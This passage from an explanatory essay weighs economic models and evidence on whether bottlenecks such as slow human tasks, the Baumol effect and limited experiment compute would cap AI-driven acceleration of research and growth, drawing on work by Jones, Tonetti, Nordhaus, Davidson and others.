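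The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, assumes that research budgets can move in this way. In one of his examples, machines account for a third of research spending and σ is 0.5. If the machines became infinitely productive at the tasks they already do, research would go 2.25 times as fast, compared with 1.5 times if the budget couldn't move.

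### Why the ceiling is hard to estimate

The forecast depends heavily on σ, but σ is hard to estimate from small changes in the inputs. When *L* doubles, output rises by 40% if σ is 5/6 and by 41% if σ is 1. Few data sets are precise enough to detect that difference, yet output has a ceiling of 32 in the first case and none in the second.

According to Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), economists often estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, while forecasts for AI involve changes of several orders of magnitude. Its range of economic estimates corresponds to a σ between about 0.45 and 0.87, which for α = 0.5 means a ceiling between just under 2 and about 100. These estimates also measure the effect of having more workers, not smarter or faster ones. And σ tends to be higher over longer periods,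 perhaps because people gradually invent better ways to use the abundant input.

Benjamin Jones nevertheless expects σ to be low in research. A computer can take a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced nearly as much. He also cites his earlier work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which estimated σ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. The estimates were below 1 in every field, with a median of about 0.5.

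This is better evidence than an estimate from manufacturing would be, but the work compared different combinations of people, not people and machines. The matrix example shows that a huge improvement in one narrow task does little for a whole field, but it is weaker evidence about an AI that improves most of the tasks at once.

The share of work that stays slow is uncertain too. *AI's most important number has never been measured* discusses the idea that three-quarters of medicine is administration, documentation and coordination, which AI models are good at. If the other quarter stays as slow as before, Amdahl's law limits the overall speed-up to a factor of four, however fast AI does the rest.

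### What happened when developers wrote more code

Software development is an early test because it has a clear sequence of steps. Developers write lines of code and save related changes together as a *commit*. They then propose changes for review in a *pull request*, and package a project as a *release* for users. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub as they adopted AI tools, and compared each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier, when AI tools were less common.

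The gains shrank at every step. With all the tools together, developers wrote about 17 times as many lines of code, but they made only 2.8 times as many commits (the 180% increase often quoted in news coverage) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. They worked on 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases. This pattern fits an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.25 between the output of one step and the human effort the next step requires. At that value, if the two inputs have equal shares, even unlimited code would raise the output of the next step by only 26%.

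The study is good evidence that a large speed-up in one step can have a small effect on the finished product, but weaker evidence about how much useful software AI adds. A release counts once whether it contains a minor correction or a year of new features, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use and most software for large businesses. On the other hand, the true gain could be smaller than 30%. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps didn't rise in any of them. Either many of the new apps were poor or users hadn't found them yet.

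Some of the shrinkage may have causes other than a bottleneck. If AI writes longer code for the same purpose, or developers use AI for changes that hardly matter, the number of lines will rise much faster than the number of releases even if people review everything promptly. The estimate of σ also assumes that human effort at the later steps stays the same, but developers who spend less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

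The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review became the constraint at Anthropic as its AI model, Claude, wrote more code. Anthropic described this as a textbook example of Amdahl's law.

However, the amount of code that Anthropic produces suggests that the bottleneck isn't absolute. In the second quarter of 2026, its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Thomas Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation organisation METR, considers a strict bottleneck, in which each piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work. If staff used to spend half their time on coding, even instantaneous coding would only double their output of code. An eightfold rise means that they are using more code for each unit of other work, for instance by testing more ideas. Kwa concludes that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective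 output. This assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion.

### The slow share can shrink

The main reply to the argument from Amdahl's law is that *p*, the share of the work that AI speeds up, doesn't stay fixed. Once AI has sped up the easy steps, developers have a strong reason to work on the remaining ones, and each step they automate raises the limit on the overall speedup.

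| Share of work sped up (*p*) | Ten times as fast | 100 times as fast | 1,000 times as fast | Instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 91 | 100 |
| 99.9% | 9.9 | 91 | 500 | 1,000 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | No ceiling |

Whether AI does 90% or 99% of the tasks hardly matters if it is only twice as fast as people, but it matters a great deal if AI is a thousand times as fast. The effect is even stronger in Benjamin Jones's example, where budgets can move to the slow tasks. If infinitely capable machines took over a quarter of the research tasks that people now do, research could go at most four times as fast. If they took over 90%, it could go at most 225 times as fast.

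When AI can do everything, σ no longer matters, because multiplying every input by 100 multiplies output by 100, however poorly the inputs replace each other. Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) makes this argument in reply to Charles Jones, whose forecasts of slow growth depend mostly on a low σ.

History gives some support to the idea that automation keeps moving on to new tasks. In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026) calculate that if American businesses had automated no further tasks after 1950, but their existing machines had improved just as quickly, about 87% of the growth in productivity up to 2023 would not have happened. The exact figure is uncertain, partly because they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks businesses had automated and when.

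The same reply came up in the discussion of AI 2027. A commenter pointed out that the forecast's "superhuman AI researcher" can, by definition, do the whole job of the best human researcher about 30 times as fast. That leaves no slow human step, though the AI could still run short of computing power for experiments. *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law* had raised the objection, and its author agreed that it rested largely on a misunderstanding of these definitions. The remaining disagreement was about how long it would take to get from an AI that excels at coding to one that can do the whole job, and how much the coding AI would speed up research in the meantime.

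People can also reorganise work so that they need less of the slow step. AI 2027's forecasters imagine an AI that chooses experiments extremely well but can't carry them out any faster, in a laboratory where carrying them out takes half of the researchers' time. If the researchers learn three times as much from each experiment, progress triples without any more experiments, exceeding the factor of two that Amdahl's law seems to allow. In 1988, John Gustafson made a similar point about parallel computing, Amdahl's original subject. He observed that people with more processors tend to tackle bigger problems, in which the part that the processors can share is often larger.

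Some slow steps have no such workaround, and AI may take a long time to learn the last few tasks. Under Amdahl's law, the maximum speedup is one divided by the share of work that remains slow, so it rises only as quickly as that share shrinks. Bayesian Investor puts the automation rate in Charles Jones's model at about 2% a year. If AI automates 2% of the remaining tasks each year, the slow share takes about 114 years to fall from 10% to 1%, which raises the maximum speedup from 10 times to 100 times. If AI instead halved the remaining share every year, the same change would take a little over three years.

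## Why automating most of the economy may raise growth only slowly

A research project with a few slow steps still needs those steps, however fast the others become. The same is true of a whole economy, but in an economy people also change what they spend money on. When machines make something cheap, people often spend a smaller share of their income on it, so further improvements in those machines add less to total growth. This is the *Baumol effect*, named after the economist William Baumol, whose 1967 paper *Macroeconomics of Unbalanced Growth* divided the economy into a progressive sector, where output per worker grows quickly, and a non-progressive one, where it grows slowly. *Revisiting Baumol's Disease* suggests thinking of them roughly as manufacturing and services.

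### An economy of gadgets and nursing

Suppose half of all workers make gadgets and the other half nurse patients. Output per factory worker doubles every five years, or about 15% a year, while a nurse can look after no more patients than before. Hospitals still have to match factory wages to keep their staff. After ten years a factory worker makes four times as many gadgets in a day, so a day of nursing costs four times as many gadgets as it used to.

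How people respond depends on the elasticity of substitution σ between gadgets and nursing. If σ is 0.5 and gadgets now cost a quarter as much relative to nursing, people buy twice as many gadgets as before for each day of nursing. Spending on gadgets therefore halves relative to spending on nursing.

| Years | Gadgets per factory worker | Share of workers and spending in gadgets | Growth of total output per year | Total output |
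|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | 7.2% | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 33% | 4.7% | 1.8 |
| 20 | 16 | 20% | 2.8% | 2.6 |
| 40 | 256 | 6% | 0.8% | 3.5 |
| 60 | 4,096 | 1.5% | 0.2% | 3.9 |

The factories never slow down, but total growth falls towards the nurses' rate of zero, and total output can never reach four times its starting level. People still do well. After 40 years they have 30 times as many gadgets, and they have almost twice as much nursing because most factory workers have become nurses. A blog post by Coey (2025) similarly argues that AI could transform large sectors and greatly raise living standards even if the Baumol effect keeps total growth low.

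If σ were above 1, spending would shift towards gadgets, and total growth would rise towards 15% a year. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity*, calls this "Baumol's cost euphoria" and looks for it in US data on 89 categories of consumer spending from 1929 to 2012. The categories whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending over time, as in the table. This Baumol effect slowed growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year, but it would be stronger if AI made productivity grow much faster in some activities than in others.

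### When machines can do every task

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2018) applies Baumol's idea to automation. In its model, the economy combines many tasks, and the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is below 1, so every task is essential. Machines gradually take over tasks from people, but growth still depends on the tasks that are hard to improve.

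Automation in such an economy spreads the existing machines more thinly across tasks, but it also concentrates workers on fewer tasks, so each remaining human task gets more workers. This second effect can be large. If people are equally good at all the tasks they still do and σ is 0.3, halving the number of human tasks has the same effect as multiplying the workforce by 2.7. If machines take over 2% of the remaining human tasks every year, the effect is the same as the workforce growing by about 2.9% a year. Steady automation can therefore produce steady growth for a very long time without a growth explosion.

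Explosive growth becomes possible once machines do every task. Output then depends only on machines, and the economy can use its output to build more of them. For example, if the economy invests 20% of its output, and each year machines produce 40% of their own value and 5% of them wear out, the stock of machines and total output both grow by 3% a year. Doubling the machines' productivity raises growth to 11%, and quadrupling it raises growth to 27%. When machines also do the research that improves machines, more output again leads to more ideas, and growth can keep accelerating.

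Nordhaus uses airline pilots to show why the last task matters. Cutting the crew from two pilots to one doubles output per pilot, but removing the last pilot makes it infinite.

### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti made the most detailed attempt to quantify this mechanism. In their model, a firm can do each task with either a worker or a machine and chooses whichever is cheaper. It switches to the machine when the two cost the same, so the switch itself saves nothing. The gain comes later, because the machine keeps improving faster than the worker would have.

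They want to explain growth in *total factor productivity*, the part of output growth that doesn't come from using more labour and capital. In their model, it equals

baseline growth + (capital's share of income) × (how much faster machines improve than people).

Baseline growth includes people getting better at their tasks and everything else that raises productivity overall. According to official figures for US private business from 1950 to 2023, productivity grew 1.2% a year and capital's share averaged 35%. To separate the other two quantities, Jones and Tonetti needed to know how quickly machines had taken over tasks, which official statistics don't measure.

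The estimates come from ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, which was given one set of instructions for listing the essential tasks in a sector, typically 100 or 150, and another for estimating what percentage of each task machines did in various years. Each task had to be one that people could do and that the sector had needed throughout the period. By these estimates, machines did 33% of the tasks in private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The human share fell from 67% to 19%, as machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining tasks each year.

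If σ is 0.3, this rate of automation has the same effect as the workforce growing by 2.4% a year. The official figures imply that the effective workforce per actual worker grew by 2.3% a year, so automation more than accounts for that growth, leaving baseline growth of −0.1%. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people to produce the observed growth in total factor productivity.

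The calculation also assumes that the tasks machines take over need at least as much labour, on average, as those they leave to people. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as complicated arithmetic, and bad at what people find easy, such as walking. They also assume that people never take tasks back from machines.

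The Baumol effect explains why, in their calculation, freezing automation in 1950 would have removed 87% of later productivity growth. Machines would have kept improving at a fixed set of tasks, making those tasks so cheap that capital's share of income would have fallen from 35% to almost nothing, instead of rising to 42%. Further improvements would then have added little to growth.

The 87% figure depends heavily on the inputs. With a σ of 0.1 the loss is 57%, and with a σ of 0.5 it is 134%, meaning productivity would have fallen. If the true automation rate was half of ChatGPT's estimate, machines improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people, and by the paper's formula almost none of the 87% remains. In their January draft, Jones and Tonetti called ChatGPT the key "weak link" in their results. I trust the 87% much less than the general conclusion that growth came from using machines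 for more and more tasks.

### What unlimited software would add

Jones and Tonetti also ask what would happen if machines became infinitely good at everything software does today. Software makes up about 2% of US GDP. The ceiling formula for a process with one unlimited input gives a gain of about 2% of GDP if σ is 0.5, and less than 1% if σ is 0.3. The gain is small because the other 98% of the economy stays as it was.

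They cite the history of computers as evidence for a low σ. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, but the share of US business income that goes to information technology rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%. Prices fell faster than use grew, as we should expect if computers can't easily replace the other inputs to production.

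The software example covers only what software does now, so it is not a forecast. It leaves out any new tasks that better software could take over and any effect on research. Doing all cognitive work perfectly would bring a larger gain, but still less than 20% if that work accounts for a third of GDP and σ is 0.3. Conversable Economist (2026) reports a similar gain of 19% from a later article by Jones, in which cognitive work accounts for half of the economy's inputs. A 19% gain with that share implies a σ of about 0.2.

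Even these estimates may be too low, because they hold the output of every other task fixed. People who used to do cognitive work could move to the remaining jobs. By my own calculation, if they all moved and were as good at those jobs as the current workers, the gain in the first case would be about 48%. In practice, retraining would probably take a while, for example for an accountant who becomes an electrician.

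AI could also have a large effect on the world while its effect on GDP is still small. Jones points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the harm, since breaking one link is enough to break a chain. Someone could use an AI with superhuman programming skills to hack the financial system long before AI had automated most of the economy.

### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti forecast growth using a model in which the economy spends a fixed share of its output on research. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, so machines take over more tasks, which raises output and pays for more research. Ideas also get harder to find, at about the rate that Bloom and colleagues estimated for the United States.

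They ran this model with two sets of numbers. In the first, AI continues the automation seen in private business since 1950. In the second, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. For each set, they considered three possible endings, because past data can't show whether machines will eventually be able to do the last few tasks.

| | History continues | Everything behaves like the computer sector |
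|---|---|---|
| Machines improve faster than people by | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth of income per person | 2.5% by 2075 | Over 6% by 2030, nearly 10% by 2040 |
| If machines eventually do every task | Explodes, but only after 2100 | Infinite income around 2060 |
| If human tasks dwindle but never quite disappear | Rises slowly towards 19% a year | Infinite income around 2060 |
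| If people always do about 3% of tasks | Eventually falls to about 0.5% a year | No infinity, and growth eventually falls |

If history continues, average income in 2060 is only 13% higher than it would be with steady growth. The three versions look almost identical for 75 years, so an economist living through any of them could not tell from GDP whether a growth explosion was coming.

In the computer simulation, most of the delay comes at the start. Growth does not approach 10% until about 2040, and all the later acceleration happens in the next twenty years. Weak links delay explosive growth in this model, but they prevent it only if some tasks are never automated.

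Jones and Tonetti derive a number, Φ, that decides what happens when human tasks dwindle without disappearing. It is roughly

Φ ≈ (people's rate of improvement + automation rate / (1 − σ)) / growth of output.

Growth explodes if Φ is above 1 and otherwise settles at a constant rate. With the historical numbers, Φ is (0.5% + 1.7%/0.7) / 3%, or about 1. With automation at 4% a year, as in the computer sector, Φ is about 2.

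The historical case is so close to the threshold of Φ = 1 that small changes can reverse the forecast. The March version of the paper gives a more exact Φ of 0.95, so growth levels off at 19% a year. In their January slides, Jones and Tonetti preferred a σ of 0.5, which gave a Φ of 1.40, and they calculated that income would become infinite in 178 years. Their calculation is the formula for the time left on a hyperbola, 1/(B·g), with Φ − 1 as the growth exponent B and 1.4% as the growth rate g.

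The near-term forecast hardly changed. In the January draft, output was 4% above trend by 2040 and 19% above by 2060. In Jones's slides from May, the figures were 4% and 15%. So the model is fairly informative about the next few decades if automation continues at its historical pace, but it isn't enough to determine whether growth eventually explodes.

### Nordhaus's tests for an approaching singularity

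Nordhaus asked what economists should see in the data if explosive growth were coming. In his model, the economy uses labour and "information capital", meaning computers, software and similar equipment. If the elasticity of substitution between them (σ) is above 1, information capital can increasingly replace labour, until the economy is almost entirely information capital producing more of itself. In one simulation, labour is constant, capital improves by 10% a year and σ is 1.25. Growth looks fairly ordinary for decades, then rises sharply after about 70 years.

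Nordhaus derived five signs of such an explosion and added a sixth test, for growth that official statistics might have missed.

| Sign | US data | Result |
|---|---|---|
| σ between capital and labour is above 1 | Estimates are close to 1 | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–2014 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It has risen by almost 0.5 points a year since 2000 | Positive |
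| Capital grows ever faster than output | The ratio of capital to output has fallen slowly since 1960 | Negative |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | It has, though the share of computers fell in the latest period | Positive |
| Unmeasured gains from information technology appear in other industries | There was no broad speed-up through 2014 | Negative |

He extended the trends in the two positive signs to see when each would reach the level at which growth passes 20% a year in the simulation. Capital's share of income would reach that level around 2100, and the share of information capital would take more than a century. He concluded that a singularity was probably at least 100 years away.

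Nordhaus's data end before modern AI, but later figures are similar. Jones, writing in 2026, still finds US growth at roughly its usual 2% a year, with no sign of an explosion. Capital's share of income has risen, which is the change Nordhaus was looking for. Jones and Tonetti's figures for private business put it at 33% in 2000 and 42% in 2023. But Nordhaus warned that economists didn't understand why capital's share was rising, and a longer run of the same trend doesn't show whether AI is the cause.

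Productivity is a better guide than total output for anyone repeating the tests, because building a data centre adds to output even if the AI inside never helps anyone produce more. Productivity also matters more in the long run because it limits how fast living standards can rise, as Syverson explains in *Understanding AI and Productivity*.

His tests are better at showing that an explosion hasn't started than at predicting when one will start. A straight-line extrapolation gives too late a date if the trend is about to accelerate, as it does in his simulation. The tests could also miss an acceleration like the one in Jones and Tonetti's model. If human tasks dwindle without disappearing, capital's share in that model stays near its present level while growth rises. Growth can also explode in the model with a σ of only 0.3, because machines eventually take over the tasks that limit output.

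### What the critics would change

In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) considers Jones and Tonetti's model very reasonable for measuring past automation but doubts it will persuade people who expect AI to transform the economy soon. The model's components would have been familiar to an economist ten years ago, and little in it is specific to AI.

One of Coey's objections is that new ideas in the model improve machines at all tasks according to a fixed pattern, so nobody can aim research at the tasks that hold the economy back. In reality, a better machine would earn the most at those tasks. This is a fair criticism, but companies have always had a reason to automate expensive work, and the historical rate of about 2% a year already includes their efforts. The objection would change the forecast much only if AI made research easier to redirect than it used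 to be.

Coey also suggests adding digital workers as an input separate from people and ordinary machines, with their own investment and rate of improvement. The supply of workers could then grow quickly, which would reduce the effect of what most slows growth in the model. But machines in the existing model can already replace people completely at any task where they are cheaper, so the new input would matter mainly if one AI system could learn a wide range of jobs, making many human tasks automatable at about the same time.

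AI may change numbers that the model treats as fixed, which I find the most convincing objection. Coey thinks AI could help scientists find and combine earlier work. This would make it easier to build new ideas on old ones, which means a higher φ in the idea equation. Jones and Tonetti set φ at −2. If it were −1 and nothing else changed, Φ in the historical simulation would rise from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth would explode. The model also has only one stock of ideas, so it can't represent an AI that improves AI much faster than it improves farming or construction.

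Some of Coey's suggestions would not clearly speed up growth by replacing people. In the model, a better computer does not make a worker more productive at their own task. If people and AI instead did a task together, AI could make the remaining human work more productive without automating it. Coey admits that suggesting such extensions is much easier than building a model that includes them.

Peter McCluskey, who writes the Bayesian Investor blog, accepts most of the model's structure but expects faster automation. Jones's fastest simulation now has growth reaching 13% by 2040, whereas McCluskey expects at least 30%. The model's historical data end between 2017 and 2023, depending on the sector, which is too early to show much effect from AI systems that can transfer what they learn from one task to another. McCluskey expects robots to do general physical work as well as a typical person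 by around the end of this decade. After that, he thinks the weak links will mostly be things like energy rather than human labour.

This disagreement seems to be common among experts. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) found that experts' forecasts differ mainly because experts disagree about how highly capable AI would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. McCluskey disagrees with Jones about both, since he expects AI to improve quickly and to be general enough to remove most of the human weak links.

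Jones and Tonetti's model can show how long a given rate of automation would take to affect growth, and how much a few remaining human tasks would limit that growth. But the rate is based on past automation, so we can't use the model to predict whether the rate under AI will differ from it. Jones cites self-driving cars as a reason for patience, because they are still spreading more than 20 years after DARPA, the US defence research agency, held its 2005 race for driverless vehicles. This is only one technology, but it shows how long it can take to automate the last part of a job.

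Jones and Tonetti list jobs that people seem likely to keep for at least several decades, including calming a confused dementia patient through the night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. But McCluskey predicts that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at any of these jobs that economic growth requires.

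## Whether scarce computing power for experiments limits self-improving AI

AI research could be fully automated much sooner than work like running a kindergarten, which may need human staff for decades. Nearly all AI research happens on computers, and the companies that build AI have strong reasons to automate it. Once it is automated, human steps would no longer slow it down, but the AIs doing the research would still need chips to test which ideas work.

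*Experiment compute* is the computing power that an AI developer uses to test research ideas, rather than to train or serve its products. A company can copy an AI that does research, but not the chips that its experiments need. Forecasters therefore ask whether a *software intelligence explosion* is possible, in which AI accelerates AI progress by improving software while the stock of chips stays fixed. Software here means everything except the chips, including algorithms, training data and the tools that turn a trained model into a working agent.

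### Returns to research

AI research has two main inputs. Researchers supply ideas and code, and chips run the tests. Leaving the chips aside for now, let *S* be software efficiency, so that when *S* doubles, the same chips can run twice as many equally capable AI systems. The idea equation then becomes

dS/dt = a·R^λ·S^(1−β)

where *R* is research effort and λ still allows for duplicated work. The exponent β, which is 1 − φ in the earlier notation, measures how quickly improvements get harder to find.

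The *returns to research*, r, are the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. In this equation, r is λ/β. If r is 2, doubling all the research ever done on a kind of software makes that software four times as efficient.

If λ is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^β times as much work as the one before. If the researchers are AI systems, each doubling also doubles their number without any new chips.

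| r | Work needed, relative to the last doubling | Number of AI researchers, relative to the last doubling | Time taken, relative to the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 2 times | 200% |
| 1 | 2 times | 2 times | 100% |
| 1.4 | 1.64 times | 2 times | 82% |
| 2 | 1.41 times | 2 times | 71% |

For other values of λ, if *R* is proportional to *S*, the right-hand side becomes a constant times S^(1+λ−β). This is the equation for hyperbolic growth with a growth exponent B = λ − β, which is above zero exactly when r is above 1. So if research needs only labour and AI supplies all of it, the condition for a software intelligence explosion is that r is above 1.

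### What a fixed stock of chips does

Now let research effort depend on labour *L* and experiment compute *K*, with an elasticity of substitution σ of 1:

R = L^(1−ε)·K^ε

The exponent ε is compute's contribution. If *K* is fixed and *L* grows in proportion to *S*, research effort grows only as S^(1−ε), and the condition for an explosion becomes

(1 − ε)·r > 1.

If compute contributes two thirds, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26%. The effective r falls to a third of its original value, so the original r has to be above 3 for each doubling to take less time than the last. With an r of 2 and a λ of 1, each doubling takes 71% as long as the last if research effort depends only on researchers, but 12% longer than the last once compute is included.

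Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive the condition for an explosion at other values of σ. If σ is above 1, abundant labour eventually makes up for the missing chips, and the condition is again that r is above 1. If σ is below 1, the fixed supply of chips puts a ceiling on research effort, as any essential fixed input would. An explosion then requires improvements to get easier to find as software gets better. They find this fairly implausible, because it would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could set off an explosion without AI.

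These conditions describe the long run. With σ below 1, research could still speed up tenfold or more before nearing the ceiling, so a takeoff could be fast for a while and then slow down.

### Estimates of r

In "The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments", written for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimate r in two ways. One method measures research effort by the number of published papers. Its central estimates are above 1 for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, and highest for language models, but they are very uncertain.

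The other method uses figures for OpenAI since ChatGPT launched in late 2022. The company's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold. If compute contributes two thirds of research effort, total effort grew about 3.2-fold a year. Language models' software efficiency grew about threefold a year, which makes r roughly 0.96.

The two-thirds figure comes from OpenAI's 2024 budget. The company spent $1 billion on research compute and $700 million on salaries, so compute made up 59% of the total. The share rises to about 75% if the calculation counts only research staff and includes their stock and a wider range of research costs. Ho and Whitfill use the average of the two percentages. With chips fixed and σ equal to 1, they have to divide all their estimates of r by three, which puts every central estimate below 1.

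None of these estimates is precise enough to settle the question, as Ho and Whitfill admit. Researchers borrow ideas from other fields, so a count of papers on language misses some of the research that improved language models. For example, the Transformer, the design behind modern language models, relies on connections between layers that owe a lot to work in computer vision. Figures for OpenAI also leave out academic research that the company used. Academic staff and computing power have probably grown more slowly than OpenAI's, so including them would reduce the measured growth in effort and raise r. Software efficiency is also hard to measure. The researchers had only its average growth rate, so they had to assume steady progress.

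Another problem is that the idea equation was designed for whole economies, where research effort grows by a few percent a year. After full automation, the number of AI researchers could grow by several orders of magnitude within a few years. Those researchers would also become more capable, and nobody knows how many average researchers one brilliant researcher is worth.

### What four laboratories bought

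Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, when chips became much cheaper relative to wages. The higher σ is, the more a company that wants to keep its costs down will increase its compute per employee in response. If chips become ten times cheaper relative to wages, compute per employee should rise about 300-fold if σ is 2.5, and not at all if σ is zero.

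Whitfill and Wu estimate a σ of 2.58 from 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. On this estimate, labour can easily replace compute, so an explosion requires only r above 1.

They then repeated the analysis using experiment compute divided by training compute, which is what matters if researchers need experiments close in size to the largest training runs. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative σ makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless without also adding large experiments.

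The two answers differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. The biggest training runs grew so quickly that an experiment of nearly the same size became more expensive, even relative to wages. Meanwhile, wages shrank as a share of research spending. When companies spend a growing share of their budget on something, it seems to be replacing their other inputs if its price is falling, but they seem unable to manage without it if its price is rising.

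The estimate near zero rests on particularly weak data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for experiment compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The number of large experiments therefore never changes in their data, although it is one of the two inputs whose relationship they want to measure. The assumption also puts training compute on both sides of the regression, which makes a close fit almost automatic.

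The estimate of 2.58 has problems too. Companies may have bought more chips because they discovered that larger models work better, not because chips were cheap. Adding the size of training runs to the regression completely changed the result, which shouldn't have happened if raw compute were the right measure. Much of the wage data also comes from job postings and similar sources. The study is useful mainly for showing that the disagreement is about whether researchers need large experiments or can learn enough from small ones.

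### Whether experiments can shrink

In Forethought's analysis of compute bottlenecks, Tom Davidson argues that researchers are limited by the number of experiments they can run rather than the number of chips they have, and that better software allows more experiments. When an algorithm becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many tests of models at a given level of ability. Forethought's longer report on automating AI research notes that better algorithms made both experiments and training runs more efficient in the past.

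If this is right, the fixed stock of chips almost drops out of the mathematics. Doubling *S* doubles both the number of AI researchers and the number of experiments. Since doubling both inputs doubles research effort, *R* is again proportional to *S*, whatever the value of σ, and the condition for an explosion is again that r is above 1.

The obvious reply is that experiments must use increasingly capable models, because researchers want to know what will improve the model they are working on now, not one from three years ago. More efficient algorithms let them run more tests on old models, but also raise the ability of the largest model that the chips can train. The number of experiments they can run near that maximum size therefore stays the same.

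Davidson answers that researchers may be able to extrapolate from experiments that use a smaller and smaller fraction of the company's compute. He also notes that the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell considerably over the past ten years, because the largest training runs grew faster than the total supply of AI chips. If such experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he thinks it hasn't.

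The historical argument is strong against the view that progress depends strictly on the number of large experiments. It is weaker against the view that total compute matters, since total compute grew throughout those years. Smaller experiments also help only temporarily unless they keep shrinking. If researchers can always learn what they need at a thousandth of full scale, they can run a thousand experiments with the compute needed for one full-scale experiment, but that number stays at a thousand as the software improves. For the acceleration to last, AI researchers must get steadily better at predicting large runs from small ones.

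In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson and a team at the University of Chicago's XLab looked at algorithmic improvements and concluded that the ones that most increase capabilities at large scale also take the most compute to find and validate. An AI company with a fixed supply of chips would then be left with mostly minor improvements. However, human researchers made these discoveries when they had little reason to economise on compute, because their supply of chips was growing quickly.

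### How high the ceiling is

Davidson also thinks the usual estimates of σ lead to absurd conclusions. Epoch AI had earlier used a σ of about 0.7, taken from American manufacturing. With that value, if compute and labour contribute equally, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could speed up algorithmic progress by a factor of only five or six. Davidson considers any maximum speed-up below 10 times implausible and has doubts about one below 30. Such researchers could design better experiments, stop failing ones early, run smaller ones and make every piece of code more efficient. A washing machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment, so a σ from manufacturing may well be too low.

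The quality of researchers also seems to matter a great deal. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one, and their median answer was six times. Under the manufacturing estimate, this improvement in staff alone would achieve almost all of the possible speed-up.

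Davidson therefore concludes that σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1, which puts the ceiling at 32 or higher. This range for σ comes from a judgment about the ceiling, so it isn't independent evidence about either. It also depends on the equal shares. If compute contributes two thirds, as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, a σ of 0.83 gives a ceiling of only 7.6. Davidson would presumably raise σ further in response, but the example shows how uncertain such intuitions are.

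Davidson also argues that a developer needs only one route to better AI that doesn't depend on large experiments. AI systems might write better tools for existing models, or produce data that trains their successors, which then produce better data. Each route has its own σ, and developers will favour whichever makes the best use of abundant labour. This seems right, because a weak-link model can't represent a choice among several methods. But nobody has shown that any of these routes could continue for many doublings without large experiments.

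Overall, Davidson expects compute to be unlikely to block an explosion in its early stages, but says that it could well do so after a few orders of magnitude of progress. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year. (*Effective compute* is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software that uses it.)

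### Experiments that would help

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from theory and the existing data, and they suggest running experiments on AI research itself. A company could randomly assign compute budgets to researchers and compare how many useful algorithms they find. If researchers with a tenth of the compute found almost as many, compute would be a weak constraint.

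Another experiment would test whether algorithms that people developed on small training runs also work on large ones. This bears directly on the argument between Davidson and Josephson. But testing an algorithm at the largest scale takes about as much compute as training a leading model, and few organisations can afford that.

Ho and Whitfill also want to know how much of what researchers call software progress comes from better training data. Controlled training runs could measure this, whereas existing studies infer it from published models that differ in many ways at once. If most of the gains came from data, Ho and Whitfill would consider an explosion less likely, although AI systems might also be able to improve data by filtering it or writing new problems.

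### Measuring the choice of experiments

The benchmark *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well AI systems use a fixed amount of computing power for experiments. It gave AI models and human experts eight open-ended research problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. Participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming so that an AI would gain no advantage from writing code faster. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on a single Nvidia H100 chip.

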